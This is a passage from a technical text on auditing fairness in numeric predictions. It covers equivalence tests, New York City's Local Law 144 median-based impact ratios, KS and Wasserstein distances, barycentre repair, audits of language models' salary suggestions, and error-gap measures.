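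An ordinary test starts by assuming there is no gap, whereas TOST starts by assuming the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the auditor needs evidence to reject that. Suppose the hospital's tolerance is $100 in either direction and it has 10,000 patients per group, which gives a standard error of about $18. The observed gap of $50 is 2.8 standard errors below $100 and 8.4 above −$100. Both figures exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, so the auditor can rule out a gap of $100 or more. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −$100 and $100 gives the same answer.

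Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply this method to insurance prices and allow three verdicts. A model passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise there is insufficient information. If the observed gap in the hospital model is $50 at every sample size, the results are:

| People per group | P-value, ordinary test | 90% confidence interval | Tolerance of $100 | Tolerance of $30 |
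|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | −$244 to $344 | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | −$43 to $143 | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | $21 to $79 | Pass | Insufficient information |
| 100,000 | below 10⁻¹⁷ | $41 to $59 | Pass | Fail |

The hospital can no longer pass because it has too few patients, or fail because its sample is large enough to detect a gap that everyone agreed to accept. The interval also gives the size of the gap in dollars. But these results cover only average errors, so a model whose errors are much more scattered in one group could still pass unless the auditor sets a separate tolerance for scatter.

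### Someone has to choose the tolerance

With 100,000 patients per group, the hospital passes or fails depending entirely on whether the tolerance is $100 or $30. The same thing happens with real data. Huang and Hooker analysed car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers, originally collected by ProPublica, for one standard driver in 923 postal areas. After allowing for claims risk and for whether an area was in Chicago, quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where at least half the residents were not White. (Insurers had disputed ProPublica's original analysis, objecting that the risk figures were an imperfect stand-in for each company's own.)

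To pass, an insurer had to keep the ratio of premiums between 0.80 and 1.25 and the gap under $18.51, which was 5% of the average premium. All 34 insurers failed because they exceeded the dollar limit. Judging by the published confidence intervals, under the ratio limit alone 17 would have passed, nine would have failed, and eight would have had insufficient information. A ratio of 1.25 allows a gap of about $92 on the average premium, five times the dollar limit.

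Another of Huang and Hooker's tests shows why a size limit is still better than relying on significance. They checked whether claims risk was partly standing in for race by fitting each insurer's prices with and without the area's racial make-up and measuring how much the coefficient for risk changed. None of the 34 changes was significant with the usual standard error, which treats the two fits as independent, but all 34 were significant with one that accounts for both fits using the same prices. The changes were the same size in both analyses, and 16 exceeded the 10% limit that Huang and Hooker had set by judgement.

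A regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Huang and Hooker put it on the company, which controls the system. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, treat a gap as acceptable until there is strong evidence that it exceeds the tolerance. They recommend this for formal findings of a violation, where a false accusation has serious consequences. They offer more sensitive tests for early warnings, but these raise more false alarms when the gap is close to the tolerance.

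The difference matters for the hospital with 10,000 patients per group and a tolerance of $30. Its confidence interval runs from $21 to $79, so neither the hospital nor a regulator can prove whether the gap is acceptable, and whichever of them has the burden of proof loses.

Jafta and colleagues found that even the cut-off for telling unfairness from chance may not carry over from one population to another. In their simulated cities, a fair system still scores above zero on their measure of disparity, by an amount that depends on the city's geography. A cut-off borrowed from a different population flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems as unfair, instead of the intended 5%. Recalculating the cut-off for each city brought that rate down to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the share of unfair systems detected also fell, from 27.4% to 22.4%. They therefore standardise the procedure for calculating the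 cut-off rather than its value.

A tolerance for the true gap, by contrast, reflects how much harm people are willing to accept, so a regulator could reasonably use the same dollar limit in two cities. Jafta and colleagues insist that regulators make such value judgements before looking at the outcomes, because anyone who chooses afterwards can get the result they want. For example, an insurer that had seen the Illinois figures would choose the ratio.

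Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises researchers to base the tolerance on the smallest effect they would care about. Medical researchers sometimes have evidence of what that is. On a 100-millimetre scale for lower back pain, for example, patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of 9 millimetres. Huang and Hooker had no comparable evidence for insurance premiums. They took their dollar and ratio limits from existing regulatory guidance, and suggest that future research should base such limits on what the extra premiums cost consumers.

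## Turning scores into pass or fail: New York City's hiring rule

The most common way to measure unfairness in a numeric prediction is to turn it into pass or fail. An auditor picks a cut-off, calculates the share of each group above it and compares the shares as if the model had approved or rejected people. The usual comparison is an impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule. It runs from 0 to 1, has no units and is easy to picture. If the groups are the same size, a ratio of 0.6 means that six people in one group pass for every ten in the other. On paper, this is the standardisable, generalisable and interpretable measure that Gursoy and Kakadiaris wanted, but the result depends on where the auditor sets the cut-off.

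### From average scores to the median

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers in the city from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked each tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law left it to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to decide how to calculate bias.

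For tools that select people, DCWP borrowed the impact ratio from federal guidelines. A ratio for tools that score people was harder to define. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), the first draft, divided each group's average score by the highest-scoring group's average. In its example, a tool rates candidates for "culture fit", and white men average 86 points while Hispanic women average 47, which gives Hispanic women a ratio of 0.55.

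A ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor added 100 points to everyone's score, the candidates' order and the gaps between their scores would stay the same, but the ratio would rise to 147/186, or 0.79. Adding more points would bring the ratio as close to 1 as the vendor wanted.

DCWP dropped the averages in December 2022 and adopted its final rule in April 2023. The rule uses a *scoring rate*, the share of a group who "receive a score above the sample's median score". Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates each group's scoring rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. The auditor does this for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Adding 100 points to every score no longer changes these ratios.

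In the rule's own example of 168 applicants, about 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The ratio for White applicants is 0.58, because 37.5% of them score above the median, compared with 64.2% of Hispanic applicants.

Some of the groups in the example are tiny. The rule lets an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4%, so they stay in. Three of the four are above the median, so their rate is 75%, tied with Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth had swapped scores with a White man just above the median, the group's rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, confirms that the department has set no requirement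 for statistical significance.

The city does not set a passing ratio, so auditors and researchers usually borrow the threshold of 0.8 from the four-fifths rule. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the federal agency that enforces workplace civil-rights laws has called that rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 does not stop an employer from continuing to use a tool that does badly, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

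### One model, four cut-offs

In the invented hospital model, the overall median prediction is $9,500, halfway between the two groups' averages. About 62.7% of group A and 37.3% of group B score above it, so the impact ratio is about 0.60. But few hospitals could give half their patients a dedicated nurse, and the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically put forward only the top 3%.

| Share of all patients above the cut | Cut-off | Group A above | Group B above | Impact ratio |
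|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about $8,130 | 88.7% | 71.3% | 0.80 |
| 50% | $9,500 | 62.7% | 37.3% | 0.60 |
| 20% | about $10,870 | 28.7% | 11.3% | 0.40 |
| 3% | about $12,560 | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.22 |

Every row uses the same model, but a hospital that enrolled 80% of its patients would just satisfy the four-fifths rule, while one that enrolled 3% would fall far short. The ratio falls as the cut rises because a bell curve thins out quickly. To clear the highest cut, a patient in group A has to be about 1.65 standard deviations above the group's average. A patient in group B has to be about 2.3 above, and far fewer people are that far above average.

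Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them makes the highest cut look like the fairest of the four rather than the least fair, because the gap is about 25 percentage points at the median but only about 4 points at the highest cut. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. At the highest cut, 95.1% of group A and 98.9% of group B miss out on extra care, a ratio of 0.96.

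### Equal medians, unequal chances

A model can also look perfectly fair at the median and be very unfair everywhere else, as Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed with constructed examples in *Local Law 144*. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits and maintains a software library, so they had a commercial interest in how the city defined an audit.

In their simplest example, scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviations are 6 and 14 and the groups are the same size:

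| Cut-off | Narrow group above | Wide group above | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 |

The two groups have equal means and equal medians, so the draft measure and the final one both give a ratio of exactly 1.00. But an employer that interviews everyone scoring above 60 would interview five times as many people from the wide group as from the narrow group. A cut-off of 40 would favor the narrow group instead.

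In another of their examples, low scorers have the same distribution in both groups, but high scorers cluster around 70 in one group and 80 in the other. Nearly all the disparity is then above the median, where an employer with many applicants and few jobs is likely to set the cutoff. Holistic AI raised a related problem before the rule became final. In a January 2023 comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, it warned that scores with two peaks could make the median measure misleading.

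Filippi and colleagues propose looking at every possible cut. Let p be the share of all candidates that an employer rejects, and let R(p) be a group's impact ratio at the cut that rejects that share. Plotting R(p) from p = 0 to p = 1 gives a curve, which they summarise in two ways:

- Area under the impact-ratio curve: ∫₀¹ R(p) dp, which is the average ratio over all cuts.
- Share of passing cuts: the proportion of values of p for which R(p) is at least 0.8.

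The area and the share of passing cuts both equal 1 if the groups have identical distributions. For group B in the hospital model, the area is about 0.60, close to the ratio at the median. The share of passing cuts is only about 0.21, because the group satisfies the four-fifths rule only if the hospital turns away no more than about 21% of patients. In the example with equal medians, the narrow group passes at about 61% of cuts, so the share of passing cuts detects a disparity that the city's rule can't.

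With equal weights, a cut that rejects 5% of candidates counts as much in these measures as one that rejects 95%, even if no employer would use one of them. Filippi and colleagues let the auditor give more weight to likely cuts, though they used equal weights in all their calculations. The share of passing cuts can also change sharply when ratios differ only slightly. A group with a ratio of 0.79 at almost every cut would score close to 0, and a group with 0.81 would score close to 1. Filippi and colleagues noticed that this measure tends towards extreme values and raises more flags than the others.

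### What the median missed in real hiring data

Filippi and colleagues also obtained data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100. The company used a cutoff of 50 to turn scores into passes and fails, so the researchers could compare the median rule with the company's actual cutoff. They had data on sex and ethnicity for most candidates, 77,460 in all. Comparing the two rules for each model and each attribute gave 20 comparisons.

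In 16 of the 20, the median and the real cut gave the same verdicts under the four-fifths rule. In three, the median missed a ratio that was below 0.8 at the real cut, and in one it flagged a ratio that was fine there. All four disagreements were about ethnicity:

| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
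| Predictor 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The three misses in 20 are weaker evidence against the median than they first appear. Predictor 1 is a near tie. Predictor 3 would have attracted attention anyway, because its ratio for Black candidates was about 0.72 at the median. Predictor 5 is the clearest miss, because the median rule flagged none of its groups even though the real ratio was well below 0.8.

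The company's cut, though, was in the middle of its scale, and Filippi and colleagues hadn't expected its results to differ much from the median's. A company that interviewed only its top few per cent would probably see larger disagreements. The city's original measure, the ratio of average scores, did worst. It never fell below 0.84 in these four comparisons, so it flagged nobody.

Researchers face the same choice whenever they turn numeric data into a yes-or-no problem. Splitting COMPAS scores between 7 and 8 instead of between 4 and 5 would group defendants differently and could make the measured disparity larger or smaller.

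### The rule in practice

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found 116 audits published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. An audit with many small groups has many chances to produce a low ratio by luck, so the 53% figure doesn't establish that half the tools discriminate. In an earlier count of individual ratios rather than whole audits, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8.

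Missing data make the ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose that 50 of a group's 100 known applicants score above the median, and another 50 applicants are of unknown race. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, its true scoring rate could be anything from 33% (50 of 150) to 67% (100 of 150). Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, under this assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

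The rule also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different jobs. The median of the pooled scores may be far from the threshold that any of them uses. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds. The rule also allows test data when an employer has too few records. Some auditors used no real applicants, and at least one produced scores with a random-number generator.

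Enforcement was weak for the first two years. The law allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. But when Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

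DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department contacts them. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but none of these changes alters the formula.

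### Is one simple ratio good enough?

The best argument for an impact ratio is that an auditor can calculate it without true outcomes. An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so an auditor can't check separation or sufficiency for most applicants. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) find the city's choice understandable for this reason, but they consider the ratio limited and misleading on its own. Both work for Eticas, which sells audit software.

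Ignoring outcomes has a cost, which the hospital example makes plain. If the hospital could predict every patient's cost perfectly, about 59.9% of group A and 40.1% of group B would be above the median, because group B's true costs are lower. The ratio would be 0.67, so even a perfect model would fail the four-fifths rule. A low ratio therefore can't tell an auditor whether the model is making mistakes or reflecting a real difference between the groups. (It may still be a reason to investigate, since group B may simply get less treatment.)

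The rule's simplicity is a good argument for it in principle, because anyone with the scores and a spreadsheet can check the result, but auditors have struggled to apply even this rule. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate can never give more than 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. They would probably not have done better with a rule that required an integral over every cut-off.

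The median is also fixed in advance, an advantage its critics underrate. If the hospital could choose its own cut-off for the audit, it could report the ratio of 0.80 from the top row of the table while enrolling only 3% of patients. A vendor whose customers use different cut-offs has no single real cut-off to report.

An audit should still report the ratio at the employer's actual threshold when there is one. That ratio is as simple as the ratio at the median, doesn't require true outcomes either, and describes what happened to the applicants. Filippi and colleagues agree that an auditor who knows the threshold should use it and treat the problem as a yes-or-no decision. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to measure disparities across the full range of scores, and suggest that the law could require auditors to publish employers' thresholds. A sensible rule would require both ratios, so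 that an employer couldn't use a good result on one to conceal a disparity in the other.

When the number is a price, there may be no real cutoff to use. Suppose half of women pay $1,500 for car insurance, half of men pay $1,100, and everyone else pays $800. The impact ratio at a cutoff of $1,000 is 1.00, because half of each group pays more than that, although women pay $200 more on average. An auditor who moved the cutoff to $1,200 would find that half of women and no men pay more than that, but would still not know how much more.

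## Measuring gaps in the predictions themselves

To find out how much more women pay, an auditor has to compare the premiums themselves instead of the shares above a cut-off. The measures for this all concern independence, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. An auditor can calculate them from each person's prediction and group, without knowing the true values. The main ones are the difference in means, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance and the Wasserstein distance. Two others, mutual information and maximal correlation, measure how much a prediction reveals about someone's group.

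### The difference in means

The simplest measure subtracts one group's average prediction from the other's. In the insurance example, women average $1,150 and men $950, so the gap is $200. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) trained linear regression models while limiting gaps of this kind. They also worked out how much of a gap other characteristics could justify, and required models to remove only the rest.

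The result is in dollars, and its sign shows which group has the higher average prediction. But it compares only averages, so it is zero in the earlier example where women's credit limits were all the same and men's were either very low or very high.

### The KS distance

The KS distance is the largest vertical gap between two groups' distribution functions:

KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|.

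To compute this distance, an auditor goes through the predictions in order, finds the share of each group at or below each one, and keeps the largest gap between the two shares. Among the eight patients from earlier, half of group B and none of group A have predictions of $8,800 or less, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, so the distance is 0.5. For the full hospital model it is about 0.25, because the largest gap is the one at the median.

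A KS distance of 0.25 means that no cut-off can make the groups' pass rates differ by more than 25 percentage points. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) wanted this kind of guarantee in *Fair Regression* because practitioners often prefer a score to a decision and choose the cut-off themselves. Their method trains a model while capping the gap in pass rates at every cut-off. The cap limits the difference between pass rates but not their ratio, which can still be very low at a high cut-off.

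Researchers also calculate the distance in different ways. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) compares the groups with each other, while Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population. With two groups of equal size, comparing with the whole population halves the result, so the hospital model would score 0.13 instead of 0.25. Hu and colleagues use the name KS for a formula that takes the largest gap over any set of values, which is a different measure called total variation. If one group's premiums were all even dollar amounts and the other's were all odd, total variation would be 1 even if the groups paid almost the same.

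The main weakness of the KS distance is that it ignores how far apart the predictions are. If every man pays $1,000 and every woman pays $1,001, the KS distance is 1, its maximum. It would still be 1 if every woman paid $2,000.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which predictions must move to make the two groups' distributions match. If the groups are the same size, an auditor can calculate it by sorting the predictions in each group, pairing them by rank and averaging the gaps. For the eight patients, the gaps are $800, $800, $600 and $800, so the distance is $750.

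In general, let Q_A(p) be the prediction that a share p of group A is at or below. Then

W = ∫₀¹ |Q_A(p) − Q_B(p)| dp = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt.

The second integral adds up the gap in pass rates over every possible cut-off. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an advantage for lenders, who usually check a model for bias before anyone has chosen a cut-off. The distance is $1 in the example where women pay $1 more than men, and $1,000 in the one where they pay $1,000 more.

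A few extreme predictions can dominate the Wasserstein distance. If a data error added $100,000 to each of the highest 1% of predictions in group A, the distance for the hospital model would double from $1,000 to $2,000. The difference in means would also double, but the KS distance would stay at 0.25. The Wasserstein distance also changes with the units, unless the auditor first replaces the predictions with ranks.

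Because the formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show which group has the higher predictions. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore split the distance into two parts, one favouring each group. Subtracting one part from the other gives the difference in means.

### When only the spread changes

In the hospital model, changing only the spread of group B's predictions gives:

| Standard deviation in group B | Difference in means | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
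|---|---|---|---|
| Half (about $775) | $1,000 | 0.40 | about $1,072 |
| Original (about $1,549) | $1,000 | 0.25 | $1,000 |
| Double (about $3,098) | $1,000 | 0.28 | about $1,485 |

Halving or doubling the spread doesn't change the difference in means. The model with half the spread looks the least fair under the KS distance, while the model with double the spread looks the least fair under the Wasserstein distance.

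Halving the spread puts group B's predictions close to $9,000, so a cut-off slightly above that separates the groups well. For example, 52% of group A but only 12% of group B have predictions above about $9,910. Doubling the spread changes many of group B's predictions by a large amount and raises some of them, so group B has the higher predictions at every rank in the top 26%. About $1,240 of the $1,485 favours group A and about $240 favours group B.

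The KS distance suits a hospital that will pick one cut-off but hasn't yet decided where. The Wasserstein distance is better for a premium, where every dollar of difference matters. Reporting it alongside the difference in means is useful because the two match only if one group's predictions are at least as high as the other group's at every rank.

### What it costs to close the gap

Chzhen and colleagues proved which model is the most accurate of all those that give every group the same distribution of predictions, if accuracy means a low average squared error. Its predictions follow the *Wasserstein barycentre*, a distribution between the groups' own that is as close as possible to all of them. To adjust an existing model, the recipe for each person is:

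1. Find the person's rank within their own group, such as the 70th percentile.
2. Look up the original prediction at that rank in every group.
3. Average those predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

In the hospital model, the prediction at the 70th percentile is about $10,812 in group A and $9,812 in group B. Both patients now get the midpoint, $10,312. Every other pair also gets its midpoint, so predictions fall by $500 in group A and rise by $500 in group B. This raises the average squared error by 500², or 250,000, from 1,600,000 to 1,850,000. The square root of that error, roughly the size of a typical error, rises from about $1,265 to $1,360.

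The added error equals the average squared Wasserstein distance between the groups' original predictions and the barycentre whenever the original model was the most accurate possible. This version of the distance squares each movement before averaging. If the gap between the groups were $2,000, the added error would be four times as large. Doubling group B's spread would raise the added error to 850,000, because predictions for patients at the extremes would have to move much further.

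*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many other ways of penalising errors. Matching people by rank still works, but a weighted average is generally no longer the right way to combine the predictions.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the recipe with salaries. Suppose that 80% of workers belong to a majority group, and that two workers with the same rank in their own groups earn $60,000 in the majority and $50,000 in the minority. Under the recipe, both would earn $58,000. The total payroll wouldn't change, because there are four majority workers for each minority worker, and each of the four would lose $2,000 while the minority worker would gain $8,000.

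An employer might prefer to close only part of the gap. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, calculated that halving unfairness adds only about 8.5% as much error as removing it completely. But they measure unfairness in squared units, so halving it would still leave a gap of about $707 in the hospital model. Cutting the gap to $500 adds 25% as much error as closing it. That is still a good trade-off, since the typical error rises by about $24 instead of $95.

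The cost varies widely in real data. Chzhen and colleagues applied the recipe to random forests, which are models that average many decision trees:

| Prediction | Groups compared | KS distance before and after | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime rates in US communities | Communities by Black share of population | 0.45 → 0.08 | 65% |
| US law students' grades | Race | 0.11 → 0.02 | 39% |
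| Grades in a US survey of young people | Race | 0.55 → 0.03 | 27% |
| Portuguese students' grades | Gender | 0.45 → 0.02 | 16% |
| First-semester grades at one university | Gender | 0.10 → 0.01 | 14% |

The models for crime rates and Portuguese grades started with the same KS distance, but the error rose four times as much for crime rates. The KS distance is a poor guide to how much the error will rise because it doesn't measure how far predictions have to move.

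The recipe also requires the model to know each person's group. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the US lender Discover, explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from using such methods. Lenders can still measure the gap by estimating each customer's group from their surname and address.

### Parity at a few chosen points

Full equality changes predictions across the whole distribution, including parts nobody has complained about. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) consider full equality too strict for most numeric predictions. They point out that British and European rules on pay reporting emphasise medians and quartiles, while lending audits use approval rates at lenders' cut-offs. Their method requires groups to match only at chosen quantiles or thresholds.

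Suppose the hospital cares only about its cut-off for automatic referral, about $12,560, and wants 3% of each group to be above it instead of 4.9% of group A and 1.1% of group B. The most accurate way to do this is to lower some predictions in group A from just above the cut-off to just below it, and raise some in group B from just below to just above. About 2% of each group get a new prediction. The average squared error rises by about 2,000, compared with 250,000 for full equality.

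This method sacrifices little because it changes so little. The difference in means is still about $990, and the KS distance is still 0.25. The method also creates an odd jump near the cut-off. A patient in group B with a prediction of $11,950 now gets referred, but one with a prediction of $11,900 still does not.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the Communities and Crime data. Matching at a few points narrowed the gaps at those points and usually reduced accuracy less than matching the whole distribution. The researchers warn that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere, and that a company could use the method to comply only superficially. New York City's hiring rule checks only the median, so it can already miss disparities elsewhere in the distribution.

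This answers the complaint about strictness well if a decision depends on a few known cut-offs. It is much less convincing for prices, because customers pay the full amount wherever they are in the distribution.

### When true values differ

The main objection to independence is that true values may differ between groups. Even a perfect hospital model would have a difference in means and a Wasserstein distance of $1,000, because that is the gap in true costs. Before the repair, the model's errors averaged zero in both groups, but afterward it would underpredict costs by an average of $500 in group A and overpredict them by an average of $500 in group B.

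A participant in an online discussion, *fairness in machine learning decisions*, compared this to closing one's eyes to real information. They suggested that once a decision accounts for income and other "allowable" variables, race should have no further effect on it. Calders and colleagues did something similar when they separated out the justifiable part of a gap. But another participant pointed out that someone then has to decide which variables are allowable.

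Defenders of independence reply that the recorded differences may be unjust. Chzhen and colleagues note that the market salaries in their example might be discriminatory, in which case a model that predicts them accurately repeats the discrimination. The hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted medical spending that was unequal, and so repeated the inequality.

If the reply is right, it also undermines the usual calculation of how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer. Suppose that patients in group B cost $1,000 less only because they get too little treatment. The $95 rise in the typical error is then measured against recorded costs that understate what group B needs. Moving the two groups' predictions toward each other would also be wrong, because group B's should rise by $1,000 and group A's shouldn't fall. The size of the gap doesn't show which side is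 right. Deciding that requires outside evidence about why the groups differ, such as a measure of health that doesn't depend on spending.

### Salaries and prices from language models

The objection is weak when the people being compared are identical. An auditor can send a language model the same request many times, changing only the person's name or sex, and any consistent gap in the numbers the model returns must come from that change.

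Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked AI models for advice on salary negotiations. In 6,000 requests that stated the candidate's sex, the recommended salary targets were on average $2,408 higher for men. The researchers then sent 80,000 requests to four models, signalling sex only through first names and pronouns. Targets were higher for men in all four, by $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap was $5,820, but the researchers emphasise the separate results because the average depends on how much weight each model gets.

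They also report the gaps divided by the standard deviation, which range from 0.14 to 0.56. If the salaries followed normal distributions with equal spreads, these figures would correspond to KS distances of about 0.06 to 0.22. The hospital model's KS distance of 0.25 is therefore a larger relative gap than any of these, even though a $15,915 difference in a salary request is a lot of money.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five older models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899.

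Besides names and pronouns, these versions differed in their descriptions, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a separate test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both sexes. The male name, title and pronouns still raised estimates in four of eight combinations, and in those cases accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The wording accounted for the rest, so the gap of up to 2.82% overstates the effect of a name alone.

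Some audits find only very small gaps. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev, a model built for quick structured decisions, to choose an opening price for a car buyer. They used 125 names and collected 25,000 responses. The only clear difference between racial groups appeared when the request stated the buyer's race and sex, and Black buyers got a price $12.30 lower, a difference of about 0.04%. However, Jev could choose only among ten prices between $28,750 and $30,895, which limited how large a gap could be.

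*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also had mixed results. On average, GPT-4 and Gemini did not offer women less than men, but the other models did. One of its charts compares the shares of men and women whose pay was above the mean. This is another pass-rate gap at a single cut-off, so it doesn't show the size of the pay gap in dollars.

The measured gap can also depend on which name or other cue signals a person's group. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number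 of comparisons.

Results can also go out of date within weeks. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares the amounts in euros that models suggested for company founders in September and October 2026. For Claude Fable 5.1, the gap between founders classed as "elite" and others grew by about €34,000. The standardised gap, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, rose only from 0.71 to 0.88 because the amounts had also become more spread out. For Mistral, the gap in euros did not rise between two versions, but the standardised gap did because the newer version's amounts varied much less.

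## Measuring gaps in prediction error

A perfect model has no gap in errors between groups, because all its errors are zero, though its average predictions can still differ. To calculate errors, an auditor needs the true values, which aren't available for most hiring tools, so these measures can't be used there.

The error parity test also compares errors, but it only shows whether the groups' error distributions differ. A simpler approach is to reduce each group's errors to a single number and subtract one number from the other.

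### Four measures, four answers

Let e be the error, Ŷ − Y, and let E_A and E_B be the averages over groups A and B. Three gaps are common:

- Mean error: E_A(e) − E_B(e)
- Absolute error: E_A(|e|) − E_B(|e|)
- Squared error: E_A(e²) − E_B(e²)

Researchers often use the absolute value of the squared-error gap, as in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025).

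Bounded group loss, one of Fairlearn's two criteria for regression, caps each group's expected loss instead of measuring the gap between groups. It requires E_g(loss) ≤ ζ for every group g, where ζ is the cap and the loss can be the absolute or the squared error.

These measures can all disagree. Suppose a hospital checks its predictions for four patients in each of three age groups, and underprediction means less care:

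| Age group | Errors | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | −$400, −$400, −$400, −$400 | −$400 | $400 | 160,000 |
| 40 to 64 | −$600, −$600, $600, $600 | $0 | $600 | 360,000 |
| 65 and over | −$1,000, $0, $0, $1,000 | $0 | $500 | 500,000 |

The youngest group is worst off by mean error, the middle group by absolute error, and the oldest group by squared error. Squared error counts a $1,000 error 100 times as heavily as a $100 one. All three groups satisfy bounded group loss if the ceiling on mean absolute error is $650.

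### Choosing what counts as worse

In mean error, overpredictions cancel underpredictions. That is reasonable if the hospital uses the predictions to set one budget for a whole group, but a patient who misses out on a nurse because of an underprediction isn't helped by another patient's overprediction. Errors don't cancel in absolute and squared error, but both measures treat overpredictions and underpredictions as equally bad, even though an overprediction may get a patient extra care. The hospital could instead average the size of the underpredictions, counting overpredictions as zero. This gives $400, $300 and $250, so the youngest group is again the worst off.

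An insurer's customers gain from underprediction, so the same errors would make the youngest group the best off. But the absolute and squared errors would be the same as for the hospital.

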